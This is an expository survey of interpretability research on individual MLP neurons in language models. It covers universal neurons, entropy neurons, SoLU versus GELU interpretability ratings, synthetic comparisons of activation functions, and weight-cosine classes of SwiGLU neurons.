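If a neuron's best matches average 0.80 and its best random mixtures average 0.25, its excess is 0.55. The subtraction is needed because the best of tens of thousands of candidates will correlate somewhat with almost anything. Because the random mixtures contain much the same information as the real neurons, a high excess shows that the other model has the same pattern on a single neuron, not just somewhere in the layer.

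Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, a threshold they noted was arbitrary. They ran the same analysis on Pythia-160M, another GELU model.

| Model | Neurons | Universal neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.2% |
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.3% |

GPT-2 medium has fewer universal neurons than GPT-2 small, despite being the larger model. Universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, but size doesn't explain why Pythia-160M, which has the same number of neurons as GPT-2 small, has less than a third as many universal ones. Those two models differ in training data, in how they encode position and in the use of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. All three models use GELU, so the share of universal neurons can vary threefold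 without any change of activation function. A similar gap between a GELU model and a SwiGLU model would therefore be weak evidence that the activation function caused it.

The share also depends on the threshold. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the matching between pairs of the five small models at three points in training, using 5 million tokens.

| Threshold | After 100,000 steps | After 200,000 steps | After 300,000 steps |
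|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Moving the threshold by 0.1 roughly doubles or halves the share, whereas the share barely changes over the last half of this period. Most universal neurons had formed by the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training, so the study cannot show when they first appeared. More than 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, rising to more than 90% in the last two layers.

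Some of the mismatch between runs may reflect real differences in what the models learned. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the predictions of small models trained from different seeds diverge during training and never fully reconverge, while those of larger models reconverge more readily. If larger models agree more in their predictions, they might also share more neurons, which would be the opposite of the trend from GPT-2 small to medium. Nobody has settled this, because training several large models from different seeds is expensive.

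### What the universal neurons respond to

Gurnee and colleagues read through many of the universal neurons and then wrote several hundred automatic tests, such as whether a token contains a digit or is a plural noun. For each neuron and test, they calculated how much of the variation in the neuron's activation the test explained. This gave them a handful of families:

| Family | What the neurons respond to | Where they are most common |
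|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One word or part of a word | First two layers |
| Previous token | The token before the current one, for example one containing a comma | Fifth to seventh layers |
| Position | How far into the text the token is | First three layers |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | No particular depth |
| Semantic | A topic or kind of text, such as medical abstracts or places in Japan | Not reported |

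Unigram neurons were the most common type of universal neuron. For 18 of the 26 English letters, GPT-2 medium has a universal unigram neuron that fires most strongly on the letter itself and less strongly on tokens that start with it. Many unigram neurons have near-duplicates in the same model, which may respond differently to the same letters at the start of a word and in the middle of one.

The search for position neurons in GPT-2 followed the procedure Voita and colleagues had used on OPT and found similar patterns. Researchers have rarely applied nearly the same test to both a ReLU model and a GELU model, as they did here. Position neurons, at least, don't seem to depend on ReLU setting negative inputs to exactly zero.

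### What they do to the prediction

A neuron's output weights are a second source of evidence about its role. Gurnee and colleagues projected these weights onto the vocabulary, as Voita and colleagues had done, and found that almost all universal neurons in the later layers affect a recognisable set of tokens. Prediction neurons make the tokens in their set more likely. One of them raises the scores of all numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years. Suppression neurons make a set of tokens less likely, such as those that contain an opening bracket. Partition neurons divide the whole vocabulary, for example by raising the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowering the rest.

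Prediction neurons become more common after the midpoint of the network, and suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers. The pattern was nearly identical in all five GPT-2 medium models and largely the same in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Strangely, suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token is in the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that these neurons fire when such a token is plausible but not certain, and that several prediction and suppression neurons together produce a better-calibrated probability than one neuron could.

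Other neurons act on attention heads, the units that copy information between tokens. A head divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens so far, and many heads place nearly all of it on the first token when there is nothing useful to copy. In GPT-2 medium, the median head's output from that token is 19.4 times smaller than its average output from other tokens, so a head that attends only to the first token adds very little. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons whose output vectors increase attention to the first token. When they removed one such neuron's contribution from the input of a head in the next layer, the head attended less to the first token and its output grew.

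### Entropy neurons, in GELU and SwiGLU models

One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium has unusually large weights but almost no direct effect on the score of any token. Training penalised large weights, so these should have shrunk if the neuron were useless. Gurnee and colleagues fixed its activation at a series of values and did the same with 20 random neurons for comparison. Raising this neuron's activation made the model's prediction less certain but hardly changed the ranking of the tokens. The researchers called it an entropy neuron because entropy is the standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is.

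Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out the mechanism of entropy neurons in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. In GPT-2 small, about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 directions have almost no effect on the output of the final matrix, which turns the stream into token scores. Entropy neurons write nearly all of their output into those directions. This makes the residual stream longer without changing any score directly, but the model rescales the stream to a standard length before it computes the scores. The rescaling shrinks the part of the stream that determines the scores, so all the scores shrink too.

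Suppose three tokens have scores of 3, 1 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. If an entropy neuron doubles the length of the residual stream, the scores become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 63%, 23% and 14%. The order stays the same, but the model is less confident.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this account by holding each neuron at its average activation and measuring the change in the model's loss, both normally and with the rescaling factor frozen. Freezing the factor removed much of the effect on loss for the six entropy neurons they had selected, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons.

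They also showed that GPT-2 small uses one of these neurons when it processes repeated text. They repeated 100 tokens of text, which normally makes the model very confident during the second pass. When they stopped the neuron's activation from rising above its first-pass average, the entropy of the second-pass predictions fell by up to 70%. The neuron normally makes a confident prediction slightly less accurate when it is right, but prevents a large error when it is wrong.

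Entropy neurons also exist in gated models. Stolfo and colleagues compared how much of their effect passes through the rescaling step:

| Model | Activation function | Share of the effect due to rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | GELU | about 80% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | about 80% |
| LLaMA2 7B | SwiGLU | about 80% |
| Pythia 410M and 1B | GELU | 30–40% |
| Gemma 2B | GeGLU | 30–40% |

Some GELU models have high values and others have low ones, and the same is true of gated models, so the activation function does not explain the difference. Dropout may explain part of it, because a version of Pythia-160M trained with dropout had more directions that were nearly ignored than a version trained without it.

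*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) found entropy neurons in two more SwiGLU models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The researchers gave the models a false statement, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, and then had them complete the same sentence. Holding the entropy neurons at their average activation made the models copy the falsehood somewhat more often. In Llama-3-8B, this changed the source of more answers than the same intervention on about 99% of random sets of neurons, but in Mistral-7B the figure was only 91%.

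The entropy neurons in GPT-2 have larger output weights than their neighbours, but those in Llama-3-8B have smaller ones. A search that requires large weights, like the one in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), could therefore miss the entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B.

These neurons show that a role first described in a GELU model can also appear in SwiGLU models, but they are too rare to reveal much about typical neurons. Tighidet and colleagues counted fewer than two per thousand neurons in the last layer.

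### Does universal mean interpretable?

Gurnee and colleagues report that universal neurons usually have a clear interpretation. Their pre-activations fit this, since they are usually negative and occasionally very high, as one would expect of neurons that each respond to one specific thing. The pre-activations of other neurons roughly follow a bell curve, the usual result of adding many small influences.

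This is weaker evidence than a blind rating would give, though. Gurnee and colleagues did not report what share of the universal neurons they could interpret, and no rater compared them with a control group of other neurons. They also designed the automatic tests after reading the universal neurons, so the tests naturally suit those neurons.

Universality doesn't strictly rule out a second meaning either. Suppose a neuron fires equally often and equally strongly on two rare, unrelated concepts, A and B, while its closest match in each of the other models fires only on A. The correlation is then about

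√(1/2) ≈ 0.71

If the baseline is below about 0.2, the neuron counts as universal even though half of its activations are unrelated to A. Much rarer extra meanings would hardly affect the correlation. Gurnee and colleagues consider this possibility for the near-duplicate neurons, which might all respond to the same common concept but each to different rare ones.

The remaining 95% or more of neurons may still have meaning. A neuron could have one clear meaning that the other runs divided between several neurons, as when one model has a neuron for capital letters and another has separate neurons for abbreviations and for shouting. Others could be polysemantic. A third group consists of neurons that fire on most tokens, nearly all of which have input and output vectors that point in almost opposite directions. They are mostly in the first quarter of the network, and few are universal. A neuron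 with opposing vectors reduces whatever it detects in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues listed this pattern among the results they could not explain, and Gerstner and Schütze later used the relationship between input and output vectors to classify gated neurons.

When Nandan and colleagues set all universal neurons to zero, the model's predictions changed substantially, especially for neurons in the first layer. They report that setting all non-universal neurons to zero changed the predictions very little. This would mean that GPT-2 small hardly needs about 94% of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe because performance in Wild and Anderson's ReLU model collapsed after they silenced a random 30%. Nandan and colleagues also describe the non-universal neurons as controls, so they may have removed a much smaller set. The result is good evidence that universal neurons matter, but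 not that the others are dispensable.

Gurnee and colleagues took the low share of universal neurons as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of a network's behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes that conclusion less secure, because it found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. A neuron can be useful for tracing a computation in one model even if it has no counterpart in other models.

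### Word sequences and contexts in Pythia

Gurnee had already led a study of what individual GELU neurons represent, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. It covered seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers started with more than 100 features, such as "this text is in French" or "this token is a verb", and looked for neurons that predicted them. For each feature, they trained a sparse probe, a simple classifier that may use only a few neurons. When limited to one neuron, the probe identifies the one that best predicts the feature.

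For 21 compound terms, such as "social security" and "prime factors", the researchers found many early neurons that fired on the full term but not on either word in other combinations. When they ran 300 million tokens of varied text through the model, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences, though they had first looked like dedicated detectors. In a larger sample, 16 of the 20 strongest activations of one such neuron came from German words beginning with "Schönhe", so someone reading those examples would have missed nearly everything else it responds to.

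Several of these neurons together can still identify a term reliably. Suppose three neurons each fire with strength 1 on "social security" and on many other word pairs, but no two of them share another pair. Their activations add up to 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for any other pair. In Pythia 1B, the summed activations of three real neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from all other word pairs in the data.

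Word sequences suit this arrangement unusually well. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows some 2.5 billion pairs, far more than the 524,288 neurons in the study's largest model. But only one pair can end at any given token, so two pairs never occur at once and cannot interfere with each other in that way.

In the middle layers, the probes found neurons that fire almost only in one context, such as French text, patents or code in the programming language Go. The Go neuron fires on the word "return" in Go but not in other languages that use the same keyword. Setting a French neuron to zero in the 70-million-parameter model raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and left other text nearly unaffected. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%, so larger models rely much less on any single such neuron.

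The researchers avoided claiming they had proven that these neurons are monosemantic. The French neuron, for instance, also fires on French names in English text, and no random sample can rule out a sufficiently rare second meaning.

### Pythia's shared neurons and OPT's dedicated detectors

The early layers of OPT and Pythia seem to differ, but this may reflect what the two studies measured rather than OPT's use of ReLU. Voita and colleagues counted the neurons in OPT-66B that passed a strict test. They found thousands of dedicated detectors for tokens and short sequences, yet fewer than one in 200 neurons in the first half of the model passed for single tokens. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* examined neurons that its probes had selected for 21 terms, and did not count dedicated detectors. Pythia could have the same small share of them without contradicting that study.

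OPT's token detectors also respond to single tokens, while the Pythia neurons respond to pairs. There are far more pairs than single tokens, so it is harder to give each pair its own neuron. The study excluded Pythia's first layer from this analysis because that layer receives only the current token as input, but it is a likely place for single-token detectors. GPT-2's unigram neurons are in the first two layers, so GELU doesn't prevent neurons from specialising in single words.

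Size is another likely cause. In OPT, the number of three-token sequences with a detector jumped at 30 billion parameters, more than four times the size of the largest Pythia model in the probing study. The families also differ in training data and architecture.

There is little theoretical reason to expect GELU to have a large effect here. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* treats it as essentially the same as ReLU in its reasoning about superposition. The paper speculates that GELU's curve near zero might let neurons compute more complex functions, but does not test this. Applying the same tests to the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model and the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model would remove the differences in size and method. To isolate the effect of the activation function, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models.

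## Experiments that change only the activation function

OPT-6.7B uses ReLU and Pythia-6.9B uses GELU. They are almost the same size, but they were trained on different text and encode position differently, so if one had more interpretable neurons, we couldn't tell whether the activation function was the reason. Such details can matter a great deal, since the share of universal neurons varies threefold even among GELU models. Comparing more published models wouldn't help much, because developers changed several things at once. For example, SwiGLU models are mostly newer than GELU models and were trained on far more text.

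Matched models have the same architecture, data and settings, and differ only in their activation function. Each model must be trained with its own function, because replacing the function in a finished model leaves weights that have adapted to the old one. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) shows this with models of 9 million and 30 million parameters, some trained with SwiGLU and others with a variant whose gate output peaks and then declines as its input grows. Both kinds reached similar losses, so a model can learn to do without large gate outputs. But suppressing those outputs in finished SwiGLU models made their predictions worse in every run.

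Matched training has a weakness too, because networks with the same activation function and the same loss can still have very different neurons. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, invented 512 concepts, compressed them into 64 numbers and trained a small network with 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover them. Since they knew every concept, they could score each neuron directly:

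r = activation for the neuron's strongest concept / sum of its activations for all concepts

Each input contains only one concept. A neuron that has an activation of 3 for one concept and 1 for another scores 0.75. Jermyn and colleagues called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss. At low learning rates many neurons were polysemantic, while at the highest rate 503 of the 512 concepts had one monosemantic neuron each and five more had two each. Starting training with a negative bias, a constant added to each pre-activation, also produced monosemantic neurons. The negative bias meant that only strong inputs could activate a neuron. The findings also held for GELU, with a slightly different training procedure.

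A matched pair trained at a single learning rate could therefore mislead. If ReLU neurons looked easier to interpret than GELU neurons, the reason might be that the learning rate suited ReLU better. A careful comparison would train each version at several learning rates and from several random starts, which takes a lot of compute for large language models.

### SoLU against GELU

The best-known matched comparison tested an activation function designed for interpretability. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic replaced GELU with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

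SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of all pre-activations in the layer. Softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to 1, with much larger weights for larger inputs. ReLU and GELU treat each neuron separately, whereas SoLU makes the neurons compete. For a layer of four neurons:

- (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), so strong neurons suppress weak ones.
- (4, 0, 0, 0) stays almost unchanged.
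- (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), so a signal spread over several neurons shrinks.

Elhage and colleagues hoped that training would put concepts on single neurons to avoid this shrinkage. But with SoLU alone, models performed like GELU models 30–50% smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. They then added a layer normalisation directly after SoLU, which removed the gap.

The SoLU and GELU models ranged from one layer to 64 layers, or about 10 million to 50 billion parameters. At every size, the SoLU model's loss matched that of a GELU model no more than 5% larger or smaller. Scores on most other tests were also similar, although SoLU seemed better at arithmetic and GELU at trivia questions. Both versions used the GELU model's training settings, so any bias from tuning probably favored GELU.

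Three of the authors then rated 60 random neurons from each version of the 1-, 16-, 24-, 40- and 64-layer models, without knowing which version a neuron came from. For each neuron, a rater spent one to two minutes on about 20 passages in which it fired strongly. The neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

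| Model size | GELU neurons rated interpretable | SoLU neurons rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers (four sizes) | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The 25-percentage-point difference in the first row is too large to be chance. With 240 neurons per version, it is more than five times the standard error. In the 64-layer models, the difference is about 25 neurons against 20, which could easily be chance. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that SoLU helps at the largest size tested, which is the closest to current models.

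Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater cannot recognise in two minutes. That would explain why the share of SoLU neurons rated interpretable fell from 60% to 42%. But GELU neurons should then have become harder to interpret too, and the share rated interpretable hardly changed. The researchers' other explanation is that something about training very deep models weakens SoLU's effect.

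The raters also applied different standards. One found about 20% of GELU neurons interpretable and the other two about 40%, while all three found about 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable. In later conversations, the stricter rater seemed less willing to ignore small activations. The comparison between GELU and SoLU can still hold despite this disagreement because the ratings were blind. The 35% figure for GELU is much less reliable on its own, and it would be a mistake to compare it with a percentage from another study with different raters.

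Elhage and colleagues also explored the SoLU models informally. They had made almost no progress with the first MLP layer of ordinary models, but with SoLU they quickly understood many early neurons. Three of these respond to the word "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none responds to the English word.

### What the extra normalisation lets through

The SoLU models have a different activation function from the GELU models and an extra normalisation. To separate the effects of these changes, Elhage and colleagues trained a 16-layer model with the normalisation but without SoLU. Its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between those of the GELU and SoLU models. This estimate is rough because it comes from 60 neurons, but it suggests that SoLU itself may be responsible for only part of the gain.

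A more serious problem is that the normalisation can undo the shrinkage that was supposed to discourage spread-out concepts. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the activations and divides the result by their standard deviation, so a weak pattern comes out about as strong as any other. Here are a concentrated signal and a spread-out one in a layer of four neurons:

| Pre-activations | After SoLU | After normalisation |
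|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

After SoLU, the largest activation in the first row is ten times the largest in the second, but after normalisation it is less than twice as large. The raters judged the activations in the middle column, but the rest of the model receives those in the last column. A concept spread over many neurons can therefore look negligible to a rater and still strongly affect the model's predictions.

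Elhage and colleagues suspected that concepts were getting past SoLU by this route. To check, one of them examined a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts, and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that reading. After the normalisation, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text than they were before it. The researcher sorted the examples informally and without blinding, so this is only suggestive evidence from a single neuron.

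About 60% of SoLU neurons had strong activations that a person could quickly explain. That doesn't mean people can understand 60% of what the layer computes, and the share they can understand might be lower than in the GELU model. The SoLU and GELU percentages also don't measure quite the same thing. In a GELU model, raters see the same activations that the next matrix receives, while in a SoLU model a further step comes in between.

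Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about the rating method. Strong activations with one clear meaning turned out to be a poor guide to whether a neuron has one meaning overall, particularly when a design pushes strong activations to be clean, as SoLU does. In the original paper, they had considered SoLU a net improvement because they understood many more neurons than before.

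Elhage and colleagues also saw the recovered performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition. Performance fell when SoLU alone discouraged the models from spreading concepts over neurons, and recovered when the normalisation made spreading possible again. However, the researchers had first added the normalisation because they thought it might make training easier, and it may have done that too.

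Brown, Godfrey and colleagues later looked for a hidden drawback of SoLU in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023). Using pairs of small SoLU and GELU models with three or four layers, they connected the early layers of one model to the late layers of another and trained only a linear map between them. The loss was higher when SoLU layers fed into GELU layers than the other way round. They conclude that GELU models' representations may contain more useful information, and conjecture that SoLU reduces the effective capacity of a layer.

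Some of this asymmetry may arise because late GELU layers are harder to connect to any earlier layers. In their control experiment, they connected a model to itself in the same way, and the GELU models had a higher penalty than the SoLU models. The models were also small, with at most 13 million parameters.

### The comparison nobody has repeated for ReLU

Neel Nanda, a co-author of *Softmax Linear Units*, trained the small models that Brown and colleagues used. He also published a list of open problems in interpretability, which included training one small model with ReLU and another with GELU and repeating the SoLU ratings. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison since, or one that includes SwiGLU. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that SoLU models have remained uncommon. OpenAI also tested sparser activation functions, but judged the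 neurons by automatically written descriptions.

Researchers do train models that would be suitable for comparing neurons across activation functions. *Geometric Monomial (GEM)* (2026) describes small BERT models that differ only in activation function, with three training runs for each. The average loss was 6.690 with ReLU and 6.688 with GELU, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. These models trained for only 3,000 steps, so their neurons may not have developed much. *Training nGPT* compares SwiGLU with squared ReLU in models of up to 30 billion parameters. SwiGLU's advantage grew to about 1% of the training loss, but training was up to 5% slower. Both papers compare the functions on loss and speed, and neither reports what individual neurons respond to.

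The rating itself would not take long. Suppose that 35% of neurons are interpretable with one function and 45% with another. Raters would need about 370 neurons from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Rating both sets at two minutes per neuron would take about 25 hours. The SoLU experiment used 60 neurons per model, which is probably too few to detect a difference of this size. Raters would also have to read weak activations as well as strong ones, which takes longer, and several training runs per function would multiply the work.

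### Four functions on the same synthetic data

The closest experiment to the missing comparison uses artificial data instead of language. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks with ReLU, GELU, ReGLU and SwiGLU on the same data. Each network had a single hidden layer of 4,096 neurons.

In their first task, every input is a list of 60 numbers and belongs to one of 25 clusters:

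- The first 25 numbers identify the cluster. For an input from cluster 7, the seventh is close to 1 and the others are close to 0.
- The next 25 are random, but one of them determines the answer. For cluster 7 it is the seventh of this group, and the answer is a fixed function of it, such as its sine.
- The last ten are random and irrelevant.

Training gives the network only inputs and answers, so it has to learn both the clusters and the rule for each. An ideal specialised neuron for cluster 7 would depend only on the two numbers that matter for that cluster.

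Abedsoltan and colleagues measured this with a specialisation score. If a neuron's input weights are w, its score for cluster c is

S = √(w_c² + w_(25+c)²) / length of w

The score is 1 if all the weight is on the cluster's two numbers. A neuron counts as specialised if it reaches 0.9 for some cluster. For a gated neuron, both input vectors have to reach 0.9 for the same cluster, which is stricter. When the researchers randomised the directions of the weights, almost no neurons passed.

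A specialised neuron can still fire on inputs from other clusters, so the paper also reports a monosemanticity score. This is the neuron's average squared activation on its own cluster, divided by the sum of its average squared activations on each of the 25 clusters. The score is 1 if the neuron fires only on its own cluster and 0.04 if it fires equally on all of them.

| Function | Active neurons | Specialised, as a share of active neurons | Average monosemanticity score of specialised neurons | Error on new data |
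|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 0.65 | 0.054 |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 0.44 | 0.023 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 0.95 | 0.012 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 0.67 | 0.005 |

These are averages over three training runs. A neuron counts as "active" if it belongs to the smallest group of neurons that accounts for 99.9% of the layer's total importance, which is calculated from the sizes of the weights.

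No function was best on every measure. GELU had the highest share of specialised neurons, ReGLU had the most exclusive ones, and SwiGLU predicted best. Two further tasks had 50 clusters and less tidy geometry, and in the second of these the answer depended on three directions per cluster instead of one. Multiplying the share of specialised neurons by the share of those with a monosemanticity score above 0.5 gives a rough overall figure for each task:

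| Function | First task | Second task | Third task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 10% | 22% | 24% |
| GELU | 36% | 49% | 56% |
| ReGLU | 42% | 75% | 95% |
| SwiGLU | 41% | 27% | 36% |

By this measure, ReGLU did best on all three tasks, narrowly on the first and by a wide margin on the other two. But ReLU networks had more clean neurons in total, about 400, 740 and 820 on the three tasks, compared with about 170, 300 and 370 for ReGLU. Their percentages were lower because they kept more than 3,300 neurons active in every task.

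In the second and third tasks, specialised ReLU and ReGLU neurons had average monosemanticity scores of 0.97 or higher, while GELU and SwiGLU neurons had scores between 0.59 and 0.72. The hard zero probably accounts for much of this. Suppose a GELU neuron's activation is 1 on its own cluster and −0.15 on each of the other 49. Its score is

1 / (1 + 49 · 0.15²) ≈ 0.48

A person looking at this neuron would probably say it has one clear meaning. The small negative outputs reach the rest of the network, but the network can easily cancel a constant output. Part of the advantage of ReLU and ReGLU may therefore come from how the score treats weak activations.

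The networks were less closely matched than the SoLU models. All had 4,096 neurons, but the gated networks had about twice as many parameters because each gated neuron has two input vectors. On the first task, the error was ten times as high for ReLU as for SwiGLU. The learning rate was the same for all four functions on that task, but the researchers chose the rates separately on the other tasks, and the ungated networks got higher ones. The average monosemanticity score of specialised ReLU neurons rose from 0.65 on the first task to 0.97 on the second, where the learning rate was more than three times as high. The data also changed, but given the results of Jermyn and colleagues, the learning rate plausibly explains part of the increase.

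Abedsoltan and colleagues give some theoretical support for the specialisation. They prove that, in a simplified version of the task, ReLU neurons with very small random starting weights almost always align with a single cluster early in training. The proof doesn't cover the other three functions, and it addresses only the direction of the weights, so it doesn't show that a neuron fires exclusively on its cluster.

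The ranking can't be carried over to language models. The networks had at least 80 neurons for every cluster, and each input belonged to exactly one cluster, so they had little need to represent several concepts with one neuron. A language model probably represents many more concepts than it has neurons, and a single token can involve several concepts at once. The experiment shows that the activation function can strongly affect how cleanly neurons divide up a task when neurons are plentiful, but not what happens when they are scarce.

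### When gating blurs a neuron

On a different task, gating made single neurons harder to read. Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to zero after 112. Here the gated and ungated layers had nearly equal parameter counts. Earlier researchers had found that networks solve this task with neurons whose activations rise and fall regularly as the sum increases. The share of each neuron's variation that came from its strongest frequency averaged 0.34 for ungated neurons and 0.17 for gated ones, over five training runs each, though individual runs varied a lot.

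They traced the difference to the multiplication. In one run, the average was 0.44 for ungated neurons, 0.36 for the gate values, 0.37 for the up values and 0.22 for their product. Trigonometry suggests why:

cos(a) · cos(b) = ½ cos(a − b) + ½ cos(a + b)

If the gate follows a wave of frequency 5 and the up value follows one of frequency 8, their product contains frequencies 3 and 13 in equal parts. A neuron's activation can therefore look mixed even when its gate and up value each follow a single frequency. Smithline and Mascioli still found the waves in combinations of neurons in the gated layers, at least as clearly as in the ungated layers.

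Gated neurons seemed easier to interpret on a counting task, in which models had to report how often each symbol occurred in a list of ten. At the layer's first projection, before the multiplication, 93% of gated neurons were selective for particular symbols, compared with 33% of ungated ones. On both tasks, gated neurons might be easy to interpret before the multiplication but have mixed outputs after it, in which case researchers would learn more from the gate and up values than from the activation.

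Smithline and Mascioli do not claim that their effect sizes carry over to large language models, but they did repeat the gated experiments with both GELU and SiLU. The average for modular addition was 0.17 with each, so the choice between these two smooth curves did not matter in these networks, although the multiplication did. They did not test ReGLU, which had produced the cleanest neurons on the clustered data.

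## What SwiGLU neurons read and write

A SwiGLU neuron reads two directions and can either add or subtract what it writes, so a full description of it has to cover three vectors and two signs. Smithline and Mascioli's networks were too small to show how language models use this extra flexibility. Gerstner and Schütze examined the weights of 12 trained language models, ten with SwiGLU and two with GeGLU.

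### Six classes from three weight vectors

For each neuron, they computed the cosines between its gate, up and output vectors, which requires no text. A cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Computing the cosines took less than a minute per model, whereas finding the texts that activate each neuron most strongly took about 25 hours for one model.

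An ungated neuron has only one such cosine, between its input and output vectors. The neuron strengthens what it detects if the two vectors point the same way, removes it if they point in opposite directions, and writes something new if they are at right angles.

A gated neuron's gate, up and output vectors have three pairwise cosines. Negating both the up and output vectors leaves the neuron's function unchanged but flips the sign of the cosine between gate and output, so that sign means nothing on its own. Gerstner and Schütze therefore use the signed cosine between up and output but only the absolute value of the one between gate and output. They treat any cosine between −0.5 and 0.5 as zero, which gives six classes. The last column shows how common each class is in OLMo-7B, an open SwiGLU model with 352,256 neurons.

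| Class | Cosine of up and output | Size of cosine of gate and output | Share in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.24% |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | near zero | above 0.5 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | near zero | below 0.5 | 54.6% |

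Suppose one direction of the residual stream stands for "the next word is *review*", and the stream currently contains 2 units of it. In an idealised enrichment neuron, all three vectors have length 1 and point along that direction. The gate and up values are both 2, so the activation is

SiLU(2) · 2 ≈ 1.76 · 2 = 3.52

The neuron adds 3.52 units, and the stream now contains 5.52. A depletion neuron with the same two input vectors but the opposite output vector subtracts 3.52 units and leaves −1.52, so the model is slightly biased against "review".

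In the conditional classes, the gate vector represents a different concept from the other two vectors. If the gate vector stands for "a verb comes next" and the other two for "review", the neuron acts only when the model predicts a verb. A conditional enrichment neuron then strengthens the evidence for or against "review" already in the stream, while a conditional depletion neuron weakens it. In a proportional change neuron, the gate and up vectors swap roles. The gate detects "review", and the up value sets how much of "review" the neuron adds or subtracts.

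Only 24 neurons in OLMo-7B match the idealised example, in that they are enrichment neurons whose gate and up vectors are also clearly aligned. One that fits this pattern, in layer 28 (counting from zero), has cosines between 0.50 and 0.71. It promotes "review" when the residual stream already points towards that word, for example at the line break after an e-book's description.

A depletion neuron in layer 31 is much harder to explain. Its output and gate vectors point away from "again", and its up vector points towards it. When the stream contains evidence both for and against "again", the activation is positive and the neuron pushes against the word. This often happens at punctuation where the next word is "meanwhile" or "instead", so the neuron may be ruling out a near-synonym. When the stream contains only evidence against "again", the activation is negative and the neuron pushes back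 towards the word. The texts that produce the strongest negative activations have no obvious connection with "again". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the stream sometimes drifts into the "not again" direction by accident, because it represents more concepts than it has dimensions, and that the neuron corrects this. The neuron also has a third behaviour, which depends on slightly negative gate values.

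Gerstner and Schütze chose example neurons they expected to be interpretable, all from the last four layers and all with a strong effect on a particular set of tokens. These neurons illustrate the classes but can't show how interpretable a typical neuron in each class is.

### From enrichment to depletion

A cosine of 0.5 is very large for vectors with this many dimensions. The residual stream in OLMo-7B has 4,096 dimensions, and the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, so the threshold is 32 standard deviations from zero. Yet 45% of OLMo-7B's neurons write to a direction they also read. In Llama-3.2-3B, the model Gerstner and Schütze describe in most detail, the figure is 25% overall and up to 50% in layers 7 to 11 of 28. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons.

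The pattern across layers is similar in all 12 models. In the early-middle layers, conditional enrichment is the most common type among neurons that write to a direction they read, and the median cosine between up and output vectors is clearly positive. The median then falls, dropping below zero in the last layers. The few late neurons that write to a direction they read are often depletion or proportional change neurons. Some models, including OLMo, also have many conditional depletion neurons in the later-middle layers. The first layer differs from model to model.

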